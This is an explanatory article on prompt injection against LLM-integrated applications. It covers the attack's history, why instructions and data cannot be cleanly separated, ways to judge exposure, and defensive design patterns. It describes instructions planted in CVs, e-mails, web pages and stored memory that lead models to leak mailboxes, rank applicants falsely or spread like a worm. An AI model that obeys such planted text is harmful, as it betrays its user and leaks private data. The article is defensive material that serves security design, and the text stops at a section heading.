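# Applications that use a language model to read outside text and act on it: record extraction, web-search assistants, application screening and inbox assistants

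## What an LLM-integrated application is and how it handles text

An LLM-integrated application is software that calls a large language model (LLM) as one component, often to process text from outside sources. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text one small piece at a time. The rest of the application is ordinary code. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes programs written in conventional languages that call the model for particular tasks, as they would call any other subroutine. A purchasing department might use such a program to summarise suppliers' letters, or a recruiter might use one to sort CVs, without writing to the model directly.

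In a plain chatbot, the person who types the message also reads the answer, so a foolish or hostile message mostly affects whoever sent it. An LLM-integrated application also takes in text from someone else, such as the author of a letter, web page or CV. Chen and colleagues count three parties, and treat the model's provider and the application's developer as trusted and the source of the data as untrusted. Untrusted text is any text in the model's input that someone other than the developer or user could have written or altered, and these applications exist largely to handle it. The distinction between the two kinds of product has blurred. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, began as a plain chatbot, but it is an LLM-integrated application when it searches the web or reads its user's e-mail.

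### One request from start to finish

Suppose a clerk opens a PDF letter from a supplier and presses a button marked "Summarise". The clerk is the user and does nothing else. The application's code fetches the letter, converts the PDF to plain text, and adds an instruction prompt, the part of the model's input in which the developer or user states what the model should do. The code then sends the text and the prompt to the model. The model receives the text that the converter extracted, which can differ from what the clerk sees on the page.

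Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give this step a compact notation. Write *s* for the instruction prompt, *x* for the data, and ⊕ for joining two strings end to end. The prompt *p* is then

*p* = *s* ⊕ *x*

and the model *f* returns the response *f*(*p*). In the clerk's case *s* is the first sentence below and *x* is everything after it.

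> Summarise the following letter in one sentence for the purchasing team. Dear Ms Okafor, from 1 March we will deliver on Tuesdays instead of Thursdays. Our prices stay the same. Please confirm by Friday that your loading bay is free. Kind regards, Brandt Paper.

A good response would state that Brandt Paper is moving its deliveries to Tuesdays from 1 March at unchanged prices and wants confirmation by Friday. The letter also contains a harmless instruction, "Please confirm by Friday", which its author meant for Ms Okafor. Nothing in the string marks it as a different kind of sentence from "Summarise the following letter", so the model has to work out from wording and position which of the two to act on. The model will almost certainly choose correctly for a letter like this one, but ordinary correspondence and the web are full of such sentences.

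The response goes back to the application's code before it reaches the clerk. In this stage, called post-processing, the code might trim the text, check that it has the expected form, and display or store it. Sometimes the response is a request for an action, such as changing a delivery day in a calendar, and the code has to determine whether to carry it out.

An outsider controls only the data, *x*. Liu and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker can put anything into the data but cannot change the instruction prompt or the model, and need not know which model it is. An attack can succeed with only this access.

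### Retrieval, tool calls and structured output

Many applications begin with retrieval, which means searching a collection or the web and placing the results in the model's input. A model can draw only on its training and its input, so for a question about last week's prices or a company's own contracts, the application has to fetch the relevant text first. It sends the question, or a search query that the model has made from it, to a search engine or a document index. It then pastes the best matches into the prompt, often with their addresses so that the answer can cite them. In Liu and colleagues' notation, *x* now contains texts by several authors, chosen by a ranking algorithm rather than by the user or the developer. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) points out that this creates a security risk, because anyone who can publish a page that a search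 is likely to return can put text into the input of a model they have no access to.

A tool call is a request by the model that the surrounding software carry out an action, such as sending an e-mail or querying a database. The guide that OpenAI publishes for developers breaks the process into five steps:

1. The application sends the prompt together with a list of available tools.
2. The model returns a call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments (a weather tool, say, with "Paris" as the location).
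3. The application runs its own code with those arguments.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its final answer, or asks for another call.

To send or look up something, the model produces text that names the action, and the developer's code carries out or blocks that action. This gives the developer a place to put a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. The fourth step matters just as much because it puts the tool's result back into the model's input as text, and if the tool was a web search or a mailbox, strangers wrote that text.

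Structured output is model output in a fixed format with named, typed fields. The developer defines the fields in a schema, usually written in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. For the supplier's letter, the schema might include a company name, a delivery day from a list of seven, and a yes or no on price changes. OpenAI promises that with its Structured Outputs feature a response will not omit a required field or invent a value outside a permitted list. This saves the developer a lot of checking, but the promise covers only the form of the output. If the letter says "Tuesday" and the model returns "Thursday", the output still fits the schema. A free-text field also accepts any text, including text that a stranger has managed to insert.

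### Four kinds of application

Record extraction turns documents into database rows. For example, a supplier's letter becomes a row with a company, a date and a delivery day. Developers often build this themselves using a feature such as OpenAI's Structured Outputs. The particular danger of record extraction is that people and programs keep using the row long after anyone has looked at the letter.

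Web-search assistants retrieve pages and write an answer from them, usually with citations. ChatGPT does this, and its Deep Research mode reads many pages to answer a single question. The untrusted text these assistants read can come from anyone with a website.

Application screening compares CVs with a job's requirements and returns a yes or no, a score or a ranking. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is a current product of this type. The applicant writes the CV and also has the most to gain from the result. This makes screening an unusually clear example of the problem, and both Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use it in their explanations.

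Inbox assistants sort and summarise e-mail, draft replies, and in some products send them. Microsoft 365 Copilot does some of this in Outlook. Anyone who knows the user's address can send text for the model to read, and the same model may have access to all of the user's e-mail.

### No firm line between instructions and data

All four depend on the model treating *s* as something to carry out and *x* as something to work on, but the way a model represents text does not enforce that difference. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model's first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has exactly one embedding per token. The word "confirm" therefore enters as the same list of numbers whether a developer wrote it in an instruction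 or a stranger wrote it in a letter. During training, the model learns, imperfectly, to infer from context whether the word belongs to an instruction or to the text to work on.

Model providers let developers label parts of the input by role (the developer's instructions, the user's message, a tool's result) and train models to give some roles priority over others. Developers can also put markers around outside text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such labels as useful but not a hard security boundary, because a label is only something the model has learned to take into account. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the internal states of several models and found that how a passage sounded mattered more than its role label.

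### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection attacks exploit this. In Liu and colleagues' definition, an attacker modifies the data so that the application performs the attacker's chosen task instead of the user's. The altered data, written *x̃*, combines the original data with an injected instruction and any material that instruction needs. The application then sends *s* ⊕ *x̃* to the model. The code, the instruction prompt and the model do not change. This definition makes success measurable, because a tester can check which of the two tasks the application performed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions.

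In direct prompt injection, the person typing into the application writes the overriding instruction. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in material the application will read, so that the model follows their instructions instead of the user's. A direct attack usually embarrasses the developer, whose product misbehaves or reveals its instruction prompt. An indirect attack usually harms the user, who may only have opened a message.

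Jailbreaking and data injection are easy to confuse with these. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its provider forbids, whereas an injected task can look harmless. For example, giving a CV top marks doesn't violate a content policy, and Chen and colleagues conclude that general safety training cannot be expected to catch such a task. Data injection means planting content that misleads the application but contains no command, such as hidden false qualifications in a CV. Liu and colleagues exclude data without commands from their definition, but it matters because even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still treat the false qualifications as true.

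The direct form came to light first, though it is somewhat unclear who deserves credit for finding it. The security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI acknowledged the report within half an hour, and Preamble kept it confidential until 22 September. Others had found the same thing by then. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, wondered whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and used the phrase "prompt-injection attack". On 11 September Riley Goodside posted public examples. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained an order to print something else, and the model printed it, even when the instruction prompt warned that the passage might contain tricks.

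A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and argued that this was a security exploit. Willison has since traced the term to the May tweet. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with reporting the problem privately and Goodside with making it public. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon used prompt injection to make it disclose its instructions and, in one case, threaten the president.

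In these early cases, the person writing to the model was also the one subverting it. A February 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker needs no direct access to the victim's application. The attacker's text reaches the model through a web page that a search retrieves, an e-mail, or a snippet that the user copies from a website. The paper showed that this worked against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions for AI systems to a Wikipedia article, while the most effective recent ones resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. The recent attacks are hard to filter because a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the context that exposes it.

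### The comparison with SQL injection

The name suggests a comparison with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's input directly into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can make the database run that fragment and, say, delete a table. Chen and colleagues trace the pattern back to payphones. The phone network signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone down the same line that carried the voice, so people with a toy whistle that produced that tone could make calls for free. In both cases control and data shared a channel, and the lasting fix was to separate them.

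For databases, the fix is the parameterised query. The program passes the command, with a placeholder for the visitor's input, as one argument and the input itself as another. The database takes its command only from the first argument, so it treats whatever the visitor types as a value, even if it looks exactly like SQL.

In 2022, Willison hoped for a way to call a model with the instruction in one parameter and the data in another. A reader replied that one GPT-3 model already had both parameters, and that injection still worked through the data parameter. Separating instructions from data at the interface achieves little if the model then processes them together. By April 2023, Willison had come to think that "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the then-current architecture.

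The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people with web security experience to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine handles commands and values as different things, but inside an LLM there is only ever the "next token", so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

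Researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data, but their methods still let some attacks through, whereas a parameterised query lets none through. Chen and colleagues put a reserved separator between instruction and data, filtered imitations of it out of the data, and trained models to ignore instructions on the data side. Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time, but an automated attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for effective strings still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%. Zverev and colleagues instead rotated the embedding of every data token by a fixed amount, so that "confirm" in a letter and "confirm" in an instruction start out as different lists of numbers. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. These were fairly small models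 with no training against attacks, so better results are possible.

Could a better model reach zero? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that none can guarantee it while trusted and untrusted text share one internal representation. Part of the argument concerns how well anyone could tell, from a representation alone, which side a piece of text came from. If the two sides are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

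*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations: 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap at all means some errors. For raw embeddings overlap is certain, since developers and strangers use the same words. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, which is where a sceptic should push. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed, and it exempts designs that enforce separation by construction, such as software outside the model that decides which actions to allow.

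*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that relies on the model. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model could resist social engineering better than a human agent. That may well be right, and it would make successful attacks rarer, but a model that is good at resisting persuasion can still fail in a way that a parameterised query does not.

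LLM applications also differ from databases in that they sometimes should follow instructions in the text they read, and better engineering of the model would not remove this difference. A website should never run a visitor's name as a command, but the clerk may reasonably tell an assistant to deal with Brandt Paper's letter, and the assistant should then act on "Please confirm by Friday". According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, following such instructions is often desirable, so something has to decide when it is safe. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and accepting that an LLM may be the wrong component for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

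## Judging how exposed an application is

Nobody can yet promise that a model will ignore every planted instruction, so anyone who builds or buys an application has to work out how much harm a successful one could do. That depends far more on the application than on the model. An instruction planted in an e-mail might spoil one summary if the application can only display text, but it might leak a whole mailbox if the application can also send e-mail. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the English text of its July 2023 warning, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says that one can judge the impact of an attack, and the effort it takes, only for a specific case and as part of a systematic risk analysis.

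### Four questions to ask

The analysis can start with four questions: who can write the text the model reads, what private data the model can see in the same session, what it can change or send, and who checks the result before it takes effect. A session is the period during which the model's input accumulates, ending when the application starts again with empty input.

The text an application reads may include writing by people other than its intended author, and people tend to overlook them when judging who could have written it. A supplier's letter may quote a customer's e-mail, and a web page may carry comments from visitors. Greshake and colleagues note that text users paste in themselves counts too. Looking at the source first doesn't reliably show what the application will read, because, as BSI points out, a page can contain text no person would see, and a web server can give a chatbot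 a different page from the one it gives a browser.

The text's author doesn't have to be hostile, either. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) gives an example in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. A company puts an instruction into a job advertisement to identify applications written with AI. An applicant who hasn't noticed the instruction asks a model to tailor a CV to the advertisement, and the model follows the company's instruction.

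Private data includes whatever the application adds to the model's input without showing the user, such as earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the instruction prompt itself. In its 2026 guidance, quoted in the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover this hidden material. In a CV screener, that would include the scoring criteria. Private data also includes what users type. In one test by Greshake and colleagues, a manipulated Bing Chat got a user to give their name in conversation and then offered a link containing it. An assistant with no access to files can therefore still collect private data by asking users for it.

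The way to find out what an application can change or send is to list its permissions, which are often wider than the features on its product page. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, gives examples in its account of OWASP's list, including an extension that needs only to read a mailbox but can also send from it, and a "read-only" database connection whose account can alter and delete records. Fetching a web page can also send data, because the server receives everything written in the requested address. A model that can fetch any page can therefore pass data to a stranger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there.

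A check is useful only if it happens before the action takes effect and the checker can notice what is wrong. BSI recommends that a person authorise potentially critical actions, but warns that a manipulated chatbot may produce credible arguments for approval, much as a fraudster would. It seems wise to show the person the action itself, including details such as the recipient, attachment or amount, and not just the model's explanation of it. A later check may be enough if the action is easy to undo, such as labelling an e-mail, but not if it is irreversible, such as sending one.

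### What an attacker could gain

Greshake and colleagues adapted earlier classifications of cyber threats into a list of six that planted text can cause: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. They sorted by threat rather than technique so that the list would stay valid as techniques change. Security specialists usually describe harm in terms of three properties a system should have: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (data and actions are correct and authorised) and availability (the system works when someone needs it). Each of the six threats damages at least one of these properties, and some damage more than one.

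Information gathering is an attack on confidentiality. The attacker wants passwords, personal details or the contents of a chat, and gets them by having the model persuade the user to reveal them or send them out through a tool. Fraud first damages integrity, because the application presents a scam as its own advice. It then damages confidentiality if the user enters a password on the page the application recommends. Greshake and colleagues suspected that people would trust a search engine's answer more readily than a phishing e-mail.

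Manipulated content is an attack on integrity: the model gives a wrong summary, leaves out a source or inserts an advertisement, without leaking any data. The danger is greater when the user can't easily check the answer, for instance because the document is very long or in a foreign language.

Intrusion and malware also begin with a loss of integrity, but they can lead to any kind of harm. In an intrusion, the attacker gains a lasting hold on the application or uses its access to reach other systems. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant with a memory and had it store an injected instruction there. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until a user asked it to read its notes, and then it followed the instruction again. Malware can be an ordinary malicious program that the model recommends, or the injected text itself, which can spread from one mail assistant to the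 next like a computer worm.

Availability attacks can make the application useless, block one of its functions, tie it up with long tasks or run up the operator's bill. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list stresses that an attacker can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost, so limiting the number of requests is no longer enough and the operator also needs to cap spending.

### Two rules of thumb

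Two published rules give a quicker first answer than a full analysis. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can place an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the system to send the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, even if the model treats the attacker's text as genuine.

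Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated the exploit, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by closing the channel that could send data out. This supports the rule, since closing the channel removed one of the three ingredients without making the model any less likely to follow malicious instructions. Closing it completely is difficult because data can leave through a web request, an image loaded from a remote server or a link the user clicks. Users who combine tools from different vendors can also create the trifecta themselves, and then no single vendor can fix it.

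Could one keep all three and add a detector for injected text? Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch, say, 95% of attacks, and a little arithmetic explains why. If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 64% for 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, should do better than this. E-mail costs next to nothing to send, so 20 attempts is not a lot to ask.

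Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by calling tools, should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a database record. The trifecta covers only data leaks, while Meta's rule also covers an agent that a stranger tricks into making a payment or deleting files. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. An agent that needs all three properties may still run, but it should not act autonomously. Its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

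Meta describes several hypothetical agents, each restricted in a different way. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it has to ask before it books or pays. A research assistant may read and contact any website, so it runs in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent can access and change a company's production systems, so it reads only material from approved authors. An agent's configuration can also change partway through a task. For example, it might search the web first and then open internal files, provided the software cuts off its outside communication before it opens them.

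### Cases the rules miss

A CV screener shows the limits of both rules. Suppose it reads one CV at a time, has no access to other files and shows a recruiter a score. The trifecta is absent, because the screener can't send anything and the only personal data in the session is the applicant's own. Under Meta's rule, the screener has one property, untrusted input, or two if storing the score counts as changing state. Yet an applicant who plants an instruction in their CV may get an interview that someone better qualified should have had. Data injection, such as hidden false qualifications, could have the same effect.

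A strict reader could call the recruitment database a sensitive system, which would give the screener all three properties and make human approval mandatory. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same product, depending on how they interpret "sensitive". Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not protect against what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's response. That label is reasonable for a chat about holiday destinations, but a screener's response is its product, and a wrong one is about the worst thing that can happen. The same is true of a search assistant whose user is deciding on a medicine or an investment.

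Limiting the assessment to a single session leaves another gap. Suppose a record extractor copies a sentence from a stranger's letter into a "notes" field. The extractor passes the assessment because it has no access to private data. A week later, an internal assistant that can see contracts and send e-mail reads the database. It passes too, because everyone in the company trusts the database and nobody listed it as untrusted input. Together, the two applications give a stranger a path from a letter to the company's contracts. Greshake and colleagues' experiment with the stored instruction has the same structure inside one product. An assessment can close this gap by treating a stranger's words as untrusted wherever they are copied and however long they are stored.

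One of Meta's suggestions is to have a mail assistant process only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. But a friend may forward a malicious message, or a criminal may take over the friend's account. Restricting senders therefore makes an attack rarer but does not rule it out, so it is a weaker guarantee than removing the assistant's ability to send mail.

Neither rule covers availability well. An application with no access to private data and no outward channel can still run up costs or stop working because of a document it reads. Having all three properties and no reliable check is a good reason to stop and redesign an application. An application with fewer may still be exposed, so the four questions need answers, particularly the one about who checks the result.

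### What official and standards bodies ask for

In a 2023 warning, BSI asks organisations that build LLMs into applications to carry out a risk analysis that explicitly assesses indirect prompt injection. It lists ways to reduce the risk: keeping out insecure sources, having a person authorise critical actions, restricting the model to only the actions its use case needs, making those actions reversible or running them in an isolated environment, and hiring people to test the system by attacking it. BSI knew of no reliable countermeasure that didn't also significantly limit what the application could do, and thought no security best practices existed yet.

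There is more guidance now, but the basic position has changed little. In August 2025 BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published a joint paper on applying "zero trust", the principle that no component should be trusted just because it is inside the organisation's network. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the advice as limiting access rights, making the system's decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. The joint paper treats indirect injection as a threat to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) quotes its warning that "residual risks may remain" even when the advice is followed in full.

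In November 2025 BSI followed with a practical guide and a checklist for developers and IT managers. Hussain's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs* describes a suggested baseline of three measures: minimise the actions the model can trigger, label the data it generates and keep its decisions traceable, and structure prompts so that instructions are separate from data. Only the first measure holds regardless of what the model does, so it is a good place to begin. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, BSI acknowledges in the guide that there is "no single bullet proof solution".

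OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers often treat it as a baseline. The current edition, published in August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first. It is also the first edition for which OWASP checked its members' votes against a record of real incidents. Invicti reports that the record held 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It says the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten.

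OWASP attributes the low count to teams defending hard against injection, so that fewer clear cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers mostly found ordinary phishing more profitable, or if the databases recorded injections under their consequences, such as a data leak. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how often these attacks happen. OWASP's advice applies however common they are. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP wants developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output may reach.

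Two other entries on the OWASP list are relevant to exposure. "Excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third, supported by both the votes and the incident record. OWASP attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, which are close to the questions about what an application can change and who checks it. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, while the incident record put it near the top, the widest gap on the list. OWASP's category includes ordinary model errors, so the record doesn't show that attackers caused these incidents. But the gap suggests that practitioners underrate wrong answers, which both rules of thumb leave out.

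The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers prompt injection under information security in NIST AI 600-1, its profile of generative AI risks, and distinguishes direct from indirect injection. Invicti notes that an appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps all ten entries to that profile and to NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework. A team that already uses NIST's framework for its reporting can use the appendix to add injection to its risk register.

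### The four applications compared

The table applies the questions to a basic version of each application. The extractor fills a fixed set of fields, the search assistant has no access to the user's files, the screener returns a score, and the inbox assistant can send replies without asking the user. Real products vary, so a buyer should fill in the table again for the product they are considering.

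| | Record extraction | Web-search assistant | Application screening | Inbox assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the text? | Anyone who can submit a document, and anyone it quotes | Anyone whose page the search may return | Applicants | Anyone who knows the address |
| What private data is in the session? | The document | The user's questions and earlier chat | The CV and the scoring criteria | The mailbox, often contacts and calendar |
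| What can it change or send? | One database row | Search queries, page requests, links in the answer | A score or ranking | Replies and new messages |
| Who checks before it takes effect? | Often nobody, once the process is routine | The user, by opening the sources | A recruiter, if the recruiter also reads low-ranked CVs | Nobody |
| Lethal trifecta? | No | In a weak form, through the chat | No | Yes |
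| Rule of Two | Passes | Passes if the chat holds nothing sensitive | Passes on a loose reading | Fails |
| Main loss | Integrity | Integrity, then confidentiality | Integrity | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Verdict | Moderate: errors are small but persist | Moderate, and higher where the answer guides a serious decision | High for the fairness of the ranking, low for data theft | High: needs approval or narrower permissions |

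Three of the four applications pass Meta's rule under at least one interpretation, and in all three the main harm is a loss of integrity. These applications have to rely on a check of the result, which is often weaker than it looks. A recruiter who reads only the 20 highest-ranked CVs out of 400 might catch an impostor among them, but won't see the good candidate whom the impostor pushed down to 21st place.

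The search assistant is the least clear case. It has no access to a mailbox, but people tell chatbots a great deal, and an assistant that requests web pages can send data out through those requests. If a user pastes in a confidential contract and asks how it compares with market practice, the assistant has all three parts of the trifecta for the rest of that session. Its exposure can therefore depend on what a user does in a given session, which is awkward for a buyer who has to make one decision for a whole company.

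### How one added permission changes the verdict

An inbox assistant that only summarises is moderately exposed. It reads new messages from strangers, can search the user's older mail for context, and shows a few lines of plain text. It has two of the properties Meta counts, untrusted input and private data. A planted instruction could make it misreport a message, hide an urgent one, or present a scam in its own confident words. These harms are real, but nothing leaves the mailbox, and the user can still compare the summary with the original messages.

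If the developer gives the e-mail summariser a tool for sending mail, perhaps so that it can send a summary to a colleague, the model and the instruction prompt barely change. But a stranger's message can now lead the assistant to search the mailbox and send the stranger what it finds. That might include password-reset messages, which could give the stranger access to the user's other accounts. The assistant can also write to the user's contacts in the user's name, and if they have similar assistants, the injected text can spread to them. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this spread on a mock mail client that could read an address book. The summariser was exposed mainly to two of their six threats, manipulated content and fraud, but the version that can send mail is exposed to all six.

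The assessment changes when the developer grants the permission, even if no user ever uses the feature, because an attacker needs only the tool behind the button. New connections and permissions change the assessment of the other applications too. A search assistant has a serious version of the trifecta once someone connects it to the company's files. If a CV screener starts sending rejection letters by itself, the recruiter no longer has time to notice a mistake.

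Exposure depends largely on how broadly the developer grants permission to send messages. If the surrounding code can send the summary only to one colleague whose address the user has entered in the settings, a stranger can't choose the recipient and the theft fails, although a misleading summary would reach the colleague as well as the user. If the assistant has to be able to write to anyone, Meta recommends that a person approve each draft. This works for a few messages a day but less well for a hundred, when people start to approve drafts without reading them. NCC Group, a security consultancy, recommends making the available tools depend on what the model has just read, so that an assistant can no longer send messages once its input includes one from a stranger.

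## Choosing a design that limits what outside text can do

NCC Group's advice to withdraw a tool once the model has read a stranger's text applies a broader principle. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. This covers the model's output as well as its tool calls, since an answer can contain a link that leaks data or a sentence that misleads another model later.

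The group, which includes researchers from IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, doubts that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. It therefore describes six patterns for building agents that do less but do it safely. In one of its examples, a clerk asks an assistant to find this month's invoices among the company's files and mail them to the accounting department. The group uses this example for only one pattern, but it can illustrate all six.

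In the simplest design, a single model has tools for searching, reading and mailing, and decides after each result what to do next. Researchers call this loop ReAct. If a file from a stranger contains an instruction to collect other documents and mail them to an outside address, the model has the tools to carry it out.

### Least privilege and sandboxing

Some precautions belong in every design. One is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. The invoice assistant needs to read only one folder, so it should not be able to read the payroll. It writes to one department, so its mail tool can reject every other address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an agent should never have more access than its user, and preferably less. Tools also need checking, because some do more than their names suggest. The standard `find` command on Unix systems can also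 run programs on the files it finds, so a purpose-built tool that only searches is safer.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can reach only the files and network connections the developer has allowed. It is particularly important when the application runs code that the model writes.

These measures are easy to add and protect even the simple loop, but they help less as the task grows. Once the assistant also has to write to suppliers, the mail tool must accept outside addresses, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits e-mail also permits a plausible e-mail containing sensitive data. The sandbox controls which channels are open but doesn't check whether the content sent through them should be sent.

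### The action-selector and plan-then-execute patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates the user's request into one or more actions from a list the developer wrote, and never sees the results. The clerk types the request, the model picks "mail invoices" and fills in the month, and ordinary code selects the files by folder or name and sends them. An instruction inside a file has no effect because no model reads it. A stranger could still get a file sent by giving it the right name, but this could also happen without a model.

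This design gives up most of what makes a language model useful for this job. The assistant can't recognise an invoice that someone saved as "scan_0047", and it has to refuse any request the developer did not foresee.

The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model see the results of its tool calls, but fixes the list of calls beforehand. The model uses only the clerk's request to write a plan: search for this month's files, read them, and send one e-mail to accounting. The surrounding software carries out those calls and refuses any others, so text in a file can't add a second e-mail. It can still change the content of the planned e-mail, because the model writes that after reading the files.

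How much else planted text can change depends on how much of each call the plan fixes. If the plan specifies the recipient, planted text can't redirect the email. If it specifies only "search, then send", planted text may be able to determine both the search terms and the address, in which case the plan protects very little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar warning about a file assistant that commits to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Together, these commands can put sensitive files on a public drive.

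The fixed plan also stops the assistant from changing its steps in response to what it reads. If the assistant learns from an invoice that the second page is in a separate file, it won't fetch that file unless the plan already included that step.

### The map-reduce and dual LLM patterns

The map-reduce design is named after a method for splitting a large computation among many machines. For example, to mail this month's invoices, the application begins with a "map" step, in which it starts a separate model instance for each file, with no tools, and asks it whether the file is an invoice from this month. The instance can answer only yes or no. The "reduce" step gathers the files that received a yes and mails them. Ordinary code can do this step, and so can another model if the output it receives from the first step is too restricted to contain an instruction.

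A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but its author could achieve the same thing by writing a fake invoice. It can't affect the other files or the recipient. This design needs one model call per file, and the model can't compare files. Duplicate invoices therefore go undetected unless the developer also extracts invoice numbers and amounts and compares them with ordinary code.

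Suppose accounting also wants a line describing what each invoice is for. This is free text, so a yes or no is no longer enough. The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, handles it with two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. A piece of ordinary software, the orchestrator, passes things between them:

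1. The privileged model asks for a description of each invoice.
2. The orchestrator has the quarantined model write the descriptions, stores them under a label such as `$SUMMARY`, and gives the privileged model only the label.
3. The privileged model requests an e-mail to accounting with `$SUMMARY` as its text.
4. The orchestrator replaces the label with the stored text and sends the e-mail.

The privileged model never receives the planted instruction, so it can't follow it. The quarantined model can follow it, and its summary may then give accounting a false bank account number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, by formal argument, that planted text can't introduce a new tool call but can corrupt an answer the plan relies on. In one of the paper's examples, the corrupted answer quotes private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. Such a leak would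 matter little in a summary sent to accounting, if accounting may read all the files anyway, but it would matter a lot in one sent to a supplier.

The privileged model also works blind. It can't see that a summary is nonsense, or that one of the invoices needs a follow-up question.

### The code-then-execute and context-minimisation patterns

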